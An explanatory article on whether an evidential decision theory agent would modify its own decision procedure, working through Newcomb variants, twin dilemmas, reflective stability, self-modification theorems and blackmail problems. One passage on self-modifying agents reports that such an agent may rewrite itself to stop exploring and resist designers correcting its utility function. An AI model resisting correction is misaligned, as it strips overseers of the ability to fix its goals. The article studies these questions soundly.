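# Would an evidential decision theory agent change its own decision theory?

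## Evidential decision theory and its rivals

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on taking that action and on everything the agent has observed so far. Less formally, it chooses the action it would most like to learn it had taken.

Two other theories compete with EDT. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Functional decision theory (FDT), which is much newer, is the rule to choose the output of one's decision function that would be best if everything that depends on that output changed with it. The three theories agree about most everyday choices but differ in problems where an agent's choice is evidence about something it does not cause.

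People normally apply these rules to choices about money, medicine or prison terms. But an agent may also be able to change how it makes decisions. For example, a person can train a habit, and a program with access to its own code can rewrite it. Whether to keep following EDT is then another decision problem, and EDT's formula applies to it.

### The EDT formula

An EDT agent gives each available action a the value

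V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

and takes the action with the largest V. Here x is the record of what the agent has observed, o is a possible outcome, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. P(o | a, x) is the probability that the agent gives to o on the supposition that it has observed x and takes a. The sign Σₒ means that the agent multiplies probability by utility for every possible outcome and adds up the products.

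The conditional probability P(o | a, x) is the probability of o and a together divided by the probability of a, both given x. It is undefined if the agent is already certain that it will not take a. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) states EDT in an equivalent form and excludes actions with probability zero. The calculations below assume that the agent gives every available action a positive probability.

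The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing is worth −8; if she does not, passing is worth 5 and failing is worth −2. The expected value of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she studies.

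Her studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one, but only the evidence enters the formula. One event can be evidence of another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, where heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next but has no influence on it.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

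| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is equal to money, EDT's values are:

V(one-box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

V(two-box) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing in their treatment of EDT. This is a slip, and they have the correct $990,000 when they work the same problem for FDT.)

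The predictor need not be nearly this accurate. If she is right with probability p whichever way the agent chooses, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing is worth more when p exceeds 0.5005, a threshold David Lewis calculated for these payoffs in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979).

A CDT agent takes both boxes. In its calculation the probability of an outcome given the action gives way to the probability of the outcome under an intervention:

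V_CDT(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a), x) · U(o)

The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To evaluate do(one-box), the agent sets its action to one-boxing in its model of the world, recalculates whatever that action causally affects, and leaves everything else unchanged. The predictor either filled box B or left it empty before the agent chose, so the action does not affect the box's contents. Let q be the agent's probability that box B is full. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

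The same textbook chapter contains another argument for this choice. Suppose that a trusted friend has looked inside box B and can signal which option would leave the agent richer. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty. The agent therefore knows her advice without looking at the signal, and the causal theorist thinks it should follow that advice even if no such friend exists.

CDT agents nevertheless tend to leave with $1,000, because the predictor foresees their choice, and one-boxers ask them why, if they are so smart, they are not rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answers for the two-boxers that there was no million for them to take when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for people who choose irrationally. He concedes that followers of EDT can consistently reject this answer. If a predictor convincingly announced a reward for whichever choice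 is irrational by EDT's standard, the announcement would give that choice the highest conditional expected utility and so make it rational by that standard. No predictor can carry out such a policy, so an EDT agent never has to grant that it could knowingly lose money by being rational in EDT's sense. Lewis calls the result a standoff.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with another person. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. Both know that they reason the same way, but neither can influence the other.

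For an EDT agent, cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates. If the agent is certain of a match, cooperation is worth $1,000,000 and defection $1,000. If it puts the probability of a match at 99%, the expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, as in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent holds the twin's choice fixed, finds that defection pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, and defects. Its twin does the same, and each collects $1,000.

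Lewis's analysis explains why the numbers agree. He argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The argument requires only that the million depend on some process that the agent cannot affect and that tends to match the agent's choice, whether or not anyone makes a forecast in advance. The decision-making of a sufficiently similar person in the same predicament is such a process.

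EDT and CDT can disagree even when the prisoners are not twins. Suppose a prisoner serves five years if both confess, one year if both stay silent, nothing if only she confesses and eight years if only her partner does. If she thinks it 80% likely that her partner will choose as she does, her expected sentence is 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 years if she stays silent. She stays silent if she follows EDT and confesses if she follows CDT.

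### Functional decision theory

FDT gives the same answers as EDT in both problems, but its method is closer to that of CDT. It relies on a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, which holds between two things when the same function fixes the behaviour of both, as with an agent and an accurate model of that agent. For example, suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design, and neither affects the other, but someone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure what the other shows, because both displays depend on the same arithmetical function.

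Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies down what her calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Coincidence does not produce subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

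An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its own decision function, where a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act:

V_FDT(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) · U(o)

P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a graph of logical and causal dependencies. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on those inputs. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of this procedure, so when the agent supposes that the procedure outputs "one-box", the prediction changes along with the act. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent takes one box. In the twin dilemma, supposing that the procedure gives a different output changes both prisoners' choices, so the agent cooperates.

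An EDT agent treats its action as evidence about everything correlated with that action, whereas an FDT agent considers only what depends on its decision function. The difference can matter when a correlation has another source, as in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer.

FDT's hypotheticals raise a problem that EDT's do not. If a function outputs "one-box" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, so to consider a different output the agent has to reason about what would follow if a logical truth were false. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. They take the graph G as given in their formula, and describe working out such graphs from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

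### Policies and updating

So far the agent has chosen a single action. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Suppose box B had a glass front, so the agent could see whether it was full before choosing. With two possible observations and two possible actions, the agent would have four policies, including "one-box whatever I see" and "one-box if the box is full, otherwise take both". In the standard problem the agent learns nothing about box B before choosing, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an action.

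EDT as defined above is an updating theory, because it conditions its probabilities on the observations x. Once an EDT agent has seen $1,000,000 behind the glass, it gives probability 1 to the box being full, and the predictor's accuracy no longer affects its calculation. An updateless agent chooses a policy using an earlier probability distribution and follows it whatever it later observes. Even after seeing the money, it ranks policies by the probabilities it held before looking, which depend on the predictor's accuracy.

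Updating is a separate matter from the dispute about causes and evidence. Updateless EDT keeps EDT's conditional probabilities and changes what the agent evaluates. It selects the policy π with the highest value of

V₀(π) = Σₒ P₀(o | π) · U(o)

where P₀ is the earlier distribution. FDT does not condition on observations either. A new observation changes which variable the agent intervenes on: having seen a full box, the agent asks what would follow if its function gave this or that output on the input "full", and it allows that under a different output it might never have seen a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects whole policies, but they use the simpler version for single actions because, as far as they can tell, the two differ only in some problems with several agents.

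### Commitment and self-modification

One of the two ways an agent can influence its later choices is to make a commitment, an action that fixes a particular later choice and leaves the rest of its decision procedure unchanged. Suppose that, before the predictor makes her prediction, someone offers a CDT agent a binding contract to take one box. The agent signs because signing causes the predictor to expect one-boxing and so to fill the box. It still uses CDT for every other choice.

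Self-modification is an action that replaces the procedure the agent will use to make later choices. The successor is the agent that runs the new procedure. If only one later choice is involved, a commitment and a self-modification may have the same effect. They differ when the agent cannot list in advance the problems it will meet, because a commitment covers only the choices specified in it, while a new procedure governs all later choices.

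The procedure an agent switches to does not have to be one of the named theories. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent that can change its procedure should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way, where the prediction has already been made and changing procedures cannot affect it. Whether an EDT agent can likewise prefer another procedure depends on what the change would be evidence of.

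Some defenders of CDT accept that a procedure worth acquiring can lead to an irrational act. On the view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person may prepare for Newcomb's problem by developing a disposition to take one box, because the disposition will prompt a favourable prediction, even though one-boxing is irrational when the time comes.

### Self-endorsement and reflective stability

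A theory endorses itself in a situation if, by its own standard, no available replacement is better than keeping it. EDT therefore endorses itself if V(keep EDT) is at least as high as V(install R) for every procedure R that the agent could install. Whether this holds can vary between situations, because it depends on the available replacements and the problems ahead.

An agent is reflectively stable if, when free to rewrite itself, it would choose only a successor with the same decision procedure. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, defines the property relative to a particular aspect of the agent's thinking, so an agent could be stable in its goals while willing to change how it decides. He contrasts it with a weaker property, reflective consistency, using the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected utility is good enough. A satisficer will approve of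 building another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But it may also approve of building an expected utility maximiser, since that would be good enough too, so it is not reflectively stable.

An agent can have stable goals without having good ones. One that cares only about the number of paperclips, for example, would build only successors that care about paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless treat self-endorsement as a mark of a correct decision theory. They say that, as far as they know, FDT is reflectively stable in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem.

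The restriction to fair problems is necessary. If a mind reader paid $1,000,000 to anyone she predicted would follow EDT, followers of every other theory would have a reason to switch, provided they could do so in time. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases because the payment depends on the agent's decision procedure and not on the choices it leads to, but they have no formal criterion for telling fair problems from unfair ones.

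## How an EDT agent values a change to its own procedure

Choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem, as *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) notes, citing the philosopher Brian Skyrms. An EDT agent solves it by comparing the expected utility of installing a new procedure with that of keeping EDT.

### The calculation

Let m be the action of installing some procedure d, and let k be the action of keeping EDT. From here on, x stands for what the agent will have observed by the time it faces the later choice, and the probabilities P already take account of everything it has observed so far. The two values are

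V(m) = Σₒ P(o | m) · U(o)

V(k) = Σₒ P(o | k) · U(o)

Both use the agent's current utility function. If d would give the successor different goals, those goals matter only because they affect what the successor will do.

To find V(m), the agent forecasts what its successor would do after each x. To find V(k), it forecasts what it would do itself if it made no change. After each x, it would take whichever action then had the highest conditional expected utility, which may not be the action it would now choose for that x. It uses these forecasts to calculate its expected utility conditional on m and on k, then subtracts V(k) from V(m). If utility equals money and paying provides no further evidence, the difference is the most the agent would pay for the change. If the difference is negative, its size is the most the agent would pay to prevent the change.

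*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which an agent can sign a contract before facing Newcomb's problem. Signing costs $300,000, and the agent must pay another $2,000 if it then takes both boxes. Signing also ensures that the predictor expects one-boxing, so box B is certain to be full. Because the agent makes only one choice after signing, the calculation is the same as for a self-modification.

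An agent that has signed would gain $1,000 by taking the second box but owe $2,000 for doing so, so it takes one box. V(sign) is therefore $1,000,000 − $300,000 = $700,000. An EDT agent that has not signed also takes one box. The predictor is right about it 99% of the time, so V(refuse) is $990,000. Signing is worth $290,000 less than refusing, so the agent refuses.

An EDT agent would pay up to $10,000 for the contract, because it expects $1,000,000 from signing, before any fee, and $990,000 from not signing. The difference comes from the predictor's 1% chance of error, which the contract removes. A CDT agent that thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty expects $501,000 from refusing the contract and taking both boxes, so it would pay up to $499,000 to sign.

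### Effects, correlations and self-knowledge

Installing a procedure can change the agent's expected utility through its effects, its correlation with predictions and with the choices of similar agents, and what it reveals about the agent.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter separate effects from news with a hidden state s, which covers facts that the agent cannot observe when it decides and that its action does not cause. An EDT agent gives s the probability P(s | a) when it considers action a, while a CDT agent uses P(s) for every action. Applying this to self-modification splits the gain into two sums:

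V(m) − V(k) = Σₛ P(s | k) · [E(U | s, m) − E(U | s, k)] + Σₛ [P(s | m) − P(s | k)] · E(U | s, m)

Here E(U | s, m) is the expected utility given s and m. The first sum holds the probabilities of the hidden state fixed and measures the modification's effects. For example, the successor may act differently or reach the same decisions with less computing time, and people who notice the modification may treat the agent differently. The second sum measures how much installing d changes the probabilities of facts that it does not cause.

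Some of those facts concern predictors and similar agents. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show this connection on a graph of Newcomb's problem that includes the agent's decision rule as a separate variable. The agent's decision is evidence of its decision rule. The rule is evidence of the predictor's forecast, which determines whether the million is in box B. An EDT agent one-boxes because of this chain. When it installs a new procedure, it chooses the rule directly, so if the predictor's forecast tracks the rule, installing a one-boxing procedure is evidence that the million is in box B. In the twin dilemma, an agent's decision is similarly evidence of what its twin, which has the same source code, does.

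An action can also be evidence about the agent's own condition. In the toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. Everitt, Leike and Hutter suppose that half of all agents have the parasite, that infected agents pet a kitten 80% of the time and that healthy agents do so 20% of the time. Petting adds 1 to the agent's utility and the illness subtracts 10. An agent that pets the kitten is 80% likely to be infected, so the expected utility of petting is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7. An agent that leaves the kitten alone is 20% likely to be infected, so its expected utility is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. An EDT agent therefore leaves the kitten alone, although petting has no effect on its health. Installing a new decision procedure could likewise be evidence that something is wrong with the agent if, for example, mostly damaged agents installed it.

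### When keeping EDT is optimal

The agent can often tell, without examining each alternative, that no modification will help. The following derivation gives a sufficient condition. It assumes that the agent will make one later choice, that a successor would have the same actions available as the agent, and that the agent will form its later beliefs by ordinary conditioning on x.

Let q be a policy, and let q(x) be the action it assigns to observation x. The expected utility of q is a weighted sum over the possible observations:

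E(U | q) = Σₓ P(x | q) · E(U | x, q)

Keeping EDT is optimal if:

1. The probability of each observation does not vary with the policy, so P(x | q) = P(x).
2. The value after x depends only on the action taken at x, as the later agent will itself assess it, so E(U | x, q) = E(U | x, q(x)).
3. Installing a procedure brings no news or benefit beyond those of the policy it leads to. If procedure d would carry out policy q_d, then V(m) = E(U | q_d), and the value of keeping EDT is likewise the value of the policy that EDT would carry out.

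For any procedure d it then follows that

V(m) = Σₓ P(x) · E(U | x, q_d(x)) ≤ Σₓ P(x) · maxₐ E(U | x, a) = V(k)

The equality on the left combines the three parts. The inequality holds term by term because, after any observation x, the action d picks is worth at most as much as the best available action. The weights P(x) are the same on both sides, so a procedure cannot make up for a worse action after one observation by making a better observation more likely. The equality on the right holds because an EDT agent that has seen x takes the action with the highest E(U | x, a). A procedure that randomises does no better, since an average of several values cannot exceed the largest.

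For example, suppose an agent will look out of the window tomorrow and then drive or walk to work. The chance of rain is 30%. In the rain, driving is worth 6 and walking 1. In dry weather, driving is worth 5 and walking 9. An agent that keeps EDT will drive if it rains and walk if it does not, which is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.1. A procedure that always drives is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 5 = 5.3, because it does as well as EDT in the rain but worse in dry weather. No procedure can do better than EDT in either case.

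The proof shows that no replacement is better than EDT, but some may be equally good. A procedure that always takes one of the best actions has the same value as EDT, so the agent is indifferent about installing it. If the installation itself would reduce value even slightly, the agent prefers to keep EDT. If there are several later choices, the same argument applies to the last one, then to each earlier one in turn, as long as the three parts hold at every step.

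Part 1 fails if a predictor decides what to show the agent by forecasting how it will respond, as in Newcomb's problem with a glass-fronted box B. Part 2 fails if the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another. Ordinary decision problems have neither feature. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) rules both out in its description of environments that are not Newcomb-like, where an agent's policy at one observation determines its actions only at that observation. Part 3 fails if the decision to modify is itself a sign of something good or bad.

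The assumption that the agent updates its beliefs by ordinary conditioning can also fail. An agent that may be one of several copies might use another rule, and *Operationalizing FDT* mentions one that leads an EDT agent to count the same evidence twice.

An EDT agent with stable goals and sound reasoning may still prefer not to leave later choices to itself. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses dynamic consistency, the principle that an agent may rationally choose a plan in advance if and only if it can rationally carry that plan out step by step. An EDT agent can violate this principle even when it knows that its desires will not change, that it will update by conditioning and that it will choose rationally later. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, it can expect to take both boxes after seeing the million, but would now prefer to be an agent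 that takes one.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If one part fails, the agent's later choices may still happen to be the ones the best policy requires. Suppose again that box B has a glass front, but box A is now empty and taking it costs $10. The predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to leave box A alone on seeing the million, so the probability of seeing a full box depends on the agent's policy and part 1 fails. An EDT agent will still leave box A alone whatever it sees, because taking it would only lose the agent $10. The predictor expects this and fills box B, so no other procedure would give the agent a better prospect.

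### Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma

In the standard version of Newcomb's problem there is only one possible observation, and it has probability 1 under every policy, so part 1 holds. Part 2 holds because there is no other observation at which the agent's behaviour could matter. Part 3 is the assumption that the predictor is right 99% of the time about the agent's final choice, whichever procedure produces it. Installing a procedure that one-boxes is then exactly as good news as one-boxing.

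The twin dilemma has the same structure if both prisoners can modify themselves and their final choices match 99% of the time. The values of keeping EDT and of installing the two rival theories are then:

| Procedure in force | Newcomb's problem | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-boxes: $990,000 | Cooperates: $990,000 |
| FDT | One-boxes: $990,000 | Cooperates: $990,000 |
| CDT | Two-boxes: $11,000 | Defects: $11,000 |

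An EDT agent would pay nothing to switch to FDT in either problem, but up to $979,000 to stop someone from switching it to CDT. A bare rule to one-box or to cooperate is worth $990,000 to the agent, the same as EDT or FDT, so adopting one would gain it nothing.

In the twin dilemma, it matters that the prisoners' final choices are assumed to match. Suppose that only one prisoner can modify herself and that the other, unaware of this, cooperates because she still thinks she faces an exact twin. The first prisoner could install a rule to defect and expect $1,001,000. The modification would break the correlation that made defection bad news, so part 3 would fail. If both prisoners can modify themselves and their final choices still match 99% of the time, a prisoner who installs that rule has strong evidence that her twin has installed it too, so she can expect only $11,000.

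### Conditioning on the next action or on the whole policy

An agent that makes a series of choices can apply EDT in more than one way. Everitt, Leike and Hutter consider an agent that alternates between acting and observing until a fixed final step. They find two natural extensions of EDT to this setting, which they call sequential action-evidential and sequential policy-evidential decision theory.

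Let h be the history so far, π the policy under consideration, a the action that π assigns to h, and e the agent's next observation, which yields utility u(e). The action-evidential value is

V(π, h) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(π, hae)]

where hae is the history extended by a and e. The policy-evidential version replaces P(e | h, a) with P(e | h, π), so the agent treats everything it would do later as evidence about what it will observe next. CDT has only one natural extension, because an agent that intervenes on its later actions learns nothing from them about earlier events.

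Both versions require a policy to be time consistent, which means the agent will still want to follow it at every later step. This requirement corresponds to forecasting the unmodified agent's behaviour in the calculation of V(k). It also means that in the policy-evidential version the agent conditions on the new history after each observation and works out again what to do, so this version is not updateless.

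In a problem where the agent may look into box B before choosing, the two versions assign different values to looking and then taking only box B whatever it contains. The policy-evidential value of this plan is $990,000, while the action-evidential value is $500,000, because looking is no evidence about the contents and the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Neither kind of agent can count on carrying out the plan, because once it sees the million, it compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. Both kinds therefore decline to look, take only box B and expect $990,000. As long as they are free not to look, they gain nothing by adopting a procedure that would take only box B even after seeing the million.

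The action-evidential and policy-evidential agents act differently in a sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem. The agent can first visit a doctor, who will remove any parasite for a fee of 4. An agent that stays away meets a kitten with probability 1 if it is healthy and 0.2 if it is infected, and both kinds of agent will leave the kitten alone. The action-evidential agent values staying away at −30/7, or about −4.3, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan to leave the kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy, so it values staying away at −110/31, or about −3.5, and does not see the doctor.

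The second figure depends on how the model treats the case with no kitten. The agent still takes a second action in that case, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter give each option a probability of one half, although the choice has no consequences. If that action is removed, the same formula gives −210/41, or about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent also sees the doctor. This is because the formula conditions on the actions the agent actually takes, so a plan about kittens is evidence of health only if a kitten appears. The policy-evidential agent stays away, as in their result, if the plan itself is a symptom, held by 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones. An agent with the plan is then 20% likely to be infected, and staying away is worth −2.

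If part 1 of the condition for keeping EDT holds, so that later parts of the policy give no evidence about the next observation at any step, then P(e | h, π) equals P(e | h, a) and the two versions of the formula give the same values. They can differ only when the agent's later behaviour is evidence about what it will see beforehand. For example, if the plan is a symptom, an agent that would leave a kitten alone has an 84% chance of meeting one, compared with 36% for an agent that would pet it.

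### A general result about self-modifying agents

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a related result for agents that can rewrite themselves at every step. In the paper's model, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. It can always keep its current policy. In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead, which changes its behaviour indirectly.

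Whether such an agent modifies itself depends on how it evaluates the future. They distinguish three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent judges future events by whatever utility function it will have at the time. Its best plan is to install a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but forecasts its later actions as if its current policy would stay in place. It is indifferent between modifications, and so may install a harmful one.
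- A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and it forecasts that the policy it installs will choose its later actions.

They illustrate the difference with a chess program that earns reward for making legal moves and for winning. The program discovers that typing a command into the game's text interface will replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would enter the command. A realistic agent would predict that its successor would value every position equally and therefore win fewer games, so it would leave its utility function unchanged.

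An EDT agent's valuation procedure is realistic in this sense. By the main theorem, if such an agent's initial policy maximises the realistic value, then every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof resembles the term-by-term argument. If a new policy would act worse than the original after some observation, installing it would have a lower expected value than keeping the original, because every observation has a positive probability. An agent that maximises expected value would therefore not install it.

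The theorem allows harmless changes, such as switching to a faster program that behaves the same way. It also applies only to histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor might behave badly in situations it will never reach. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had earlier shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain would never modify itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop that restriction and show that the agent's modifications are still harmless when it can break ties in any way.

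The result depends on an assumption called modification independence. Modifications must not affect the agent's utility function or its beliefs about what it will observe, given its earlier observations and its actions in the world. The paper describes the condition on beliefs as mainly technical, and as reasonable if the environment has no access to the agent's internals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) makes the same assumption for agents that are not perfectly rational.

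The assumption matters much more in problems with predictors. An EDT agent can use its own conditional probabilities as the beliefs in the model. Standard Newcomb then fits the model, with the predictor's accuracy represented as a 99% chance of receiving the million after one-boxing. But the model does not fit a problem where the predictor reads the agent's code and decides what to show the agent, because what the agent observes then depends on which policy it has installed.

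The theorem also requires the agent to maximise expected utility from the start. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that designers may want an agent to occasionally try random actions, so that it does not settle on a mistaken model of the world. The agent usually expects such exploration to lower its utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. It may also resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function, since it would judge the correction by the function they want to replace.

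## Cases where modification pays

An EDT agent may prefer one policy before making an observation and a different one afterwards. If so, it can gain by binding itself before the observation, or by installing a procedure that will carry out the policy it prefers at that point.

The calculations below set utility equal to money. They also assume that the agent modifies itself before anyone predicts its behaviour, that predictors are as accurate about a modified agent as about an unmodified one, and that the choice to modify gives the agent no other evidence.

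### Transparent Newcomb

Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem keeps the sums and the 99% accurate predictor but makes both boxes transparent. The predictor fills box B if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full, and otherwise leaves box B empty.

An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues explain that its choice is no longer evidence about the prediction, because the agent already knows what the predictor did.

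Before it sees the boxes, the agent can compare all four policies:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | Take both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 |
| Take only box B | Take only box B | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
| Take both | Take only box B | 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $10,010 |

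An agent that keeps EDT will take both boxes whatever it sees, so its expected payoff is $11,000. The best policy has an expected payoff of $990,010, so the agent would pay up to $979,010 in advance for a procedure that carries it out. Under that policy, the agent gives up $1,000 whenever box B is full, but the chance of a full box rises from 1% to 99%.

Modification can pay even if the predictor is much less accurate. If she is right with probability p, the best policy is worth 1,999,000p − 1,000,000 dollars more than EDT's own behaviour, which is a gain whenever p is above about 0.50025.

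Instead of adopting the new procedure, the agent could sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking box A when box B is full, like the one in Everitt, Leike and Hutter's example. It would then take one box while still following EDT.

An agent that cannot bind itself may try to avoid the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, although economists usually hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe a version they call Optional Newcomb, in which the experimenters reveal what is in box B unless the agent pays them $1. The predictor reliably forecasts both whether the agent will pay and how many boxes it will take.

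An EDT agent knows that it will take both boxes if it learns the contents, and only box B if it does not. At 99% accuracy, learning the contents is worth $11,000 and staying ignorant is worth $990,000 before the fee. The agent would pay up to $979,000 to stay ignorant, so it pays the $1. Isaacs and Levinstein note that it would rather save the dollar and commit its later self to one-boxing, but the problem does not offer that option. If it did, the agent would pay at most $1 for the commitment, since it could get the same $990,000 by paying $1 to stay ignorant. A modification is worth less when the agent has another cheap way to control its later choice.

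### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert. She offers it a lift to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and give her the money. She cannot enforce the deal, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once an EDT agent reaches the city, it already knows that it has survived. Paying would only lose it $1,000, so it does not pay. If it understands itself well enough to foresee this while still in the desert, it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave it there.

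While it is still in the desert, the agent values the two policies as follows:

V(pay in the city) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990

V(keep the money) = 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000

The difference is again $979,010. Both figures are $1,001,000 lower than in transparent Newcomb, because the payoff for each outcome is lower by that amount. The rescue corresponds to the million in box B, and the driver's fee to the $1,000 that a one-boxer leaves behind.

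Yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the wording may be responsible. The box problem makes readers picture money left on a table, while the driver problem makes them picture a death in the desert, and cheating a rescuer also seems morally wrong. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation are weak evidence about what is rational.

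The moral difference can matter to an EDT agent if the agent's utility function includes it. An agent that would give up more than $1,000 to keep a promise will pay the driver without modifying itself. The $979,010 gain applies to an agent that cares only about its money and survival.

### Mechanical blackmail

The better policy in the last two problems makes a welcome observation more likely. In mechanical blackmail, it makes an unwelcome one less likely.

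A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it within 24 hours unless the agent sends her $1,000. Once she starts the program, she cannot stop it herself. She starts it and sends the blackmail letter only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

By the time the letter arrives, the program is already running. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so an EDT agent pays. The blackmailer can foresee this and therefore has a strong incentive to start the program.

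Before the blackmailer makes her prediction, the agent can ask what each policy would cost. Suppose that she always blackmails an agent that would pay, and blackmails an agent that would refuse with probability ε, the chance that she wrongly expects it to pay. Then

V(pay) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × ε

Refusing is better if ε is less than 0.1%. If the blackmailer never errs, the agent would pay up to $1,000 to commit to refusing. If ε is 0.09%, refusing costs $900 in expectation, so the commitment is worth only $100. If ε is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 in expectation, and the agent would pay up to $100 to avoid the commitment.

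Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent refuses in the 0.09% case but would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. The second figure appears to be a misprint for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing costs only $110 in expectation, much less than paying.

The larger the threatened loss is relative to the demand, the less accurately the person making the threat has to predict the agent for a commitment to refuse to be worthwhile. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a similar case in which a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays him $100 million. The researcher would suffer the same loss, so he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay. If the loss is exactly $150 million, refusing is the better policy as long as his chance of wrongly expecting payment is below two-thirds. If he never makes this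 mistake, a commitment to refuse saves the agent $100 million.

In both cases, a committed agent may still be unlucky. If the blackmailer misjudges it and starts the program, the agent will lose $1,000,000 instead of the $1,000 it could have paid. It accepts this risk in advance because committing to refuse makes the letter much less likely to arrive.

### XOR blackmail

Paying the mechanical blackmailer at least stops the program, but paying in XOR blackmail prevents nothing, and an EDT agent does it only because paying is good news. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* introduced the problem as "evidential blackmail". The newer name comes from the logical operation "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

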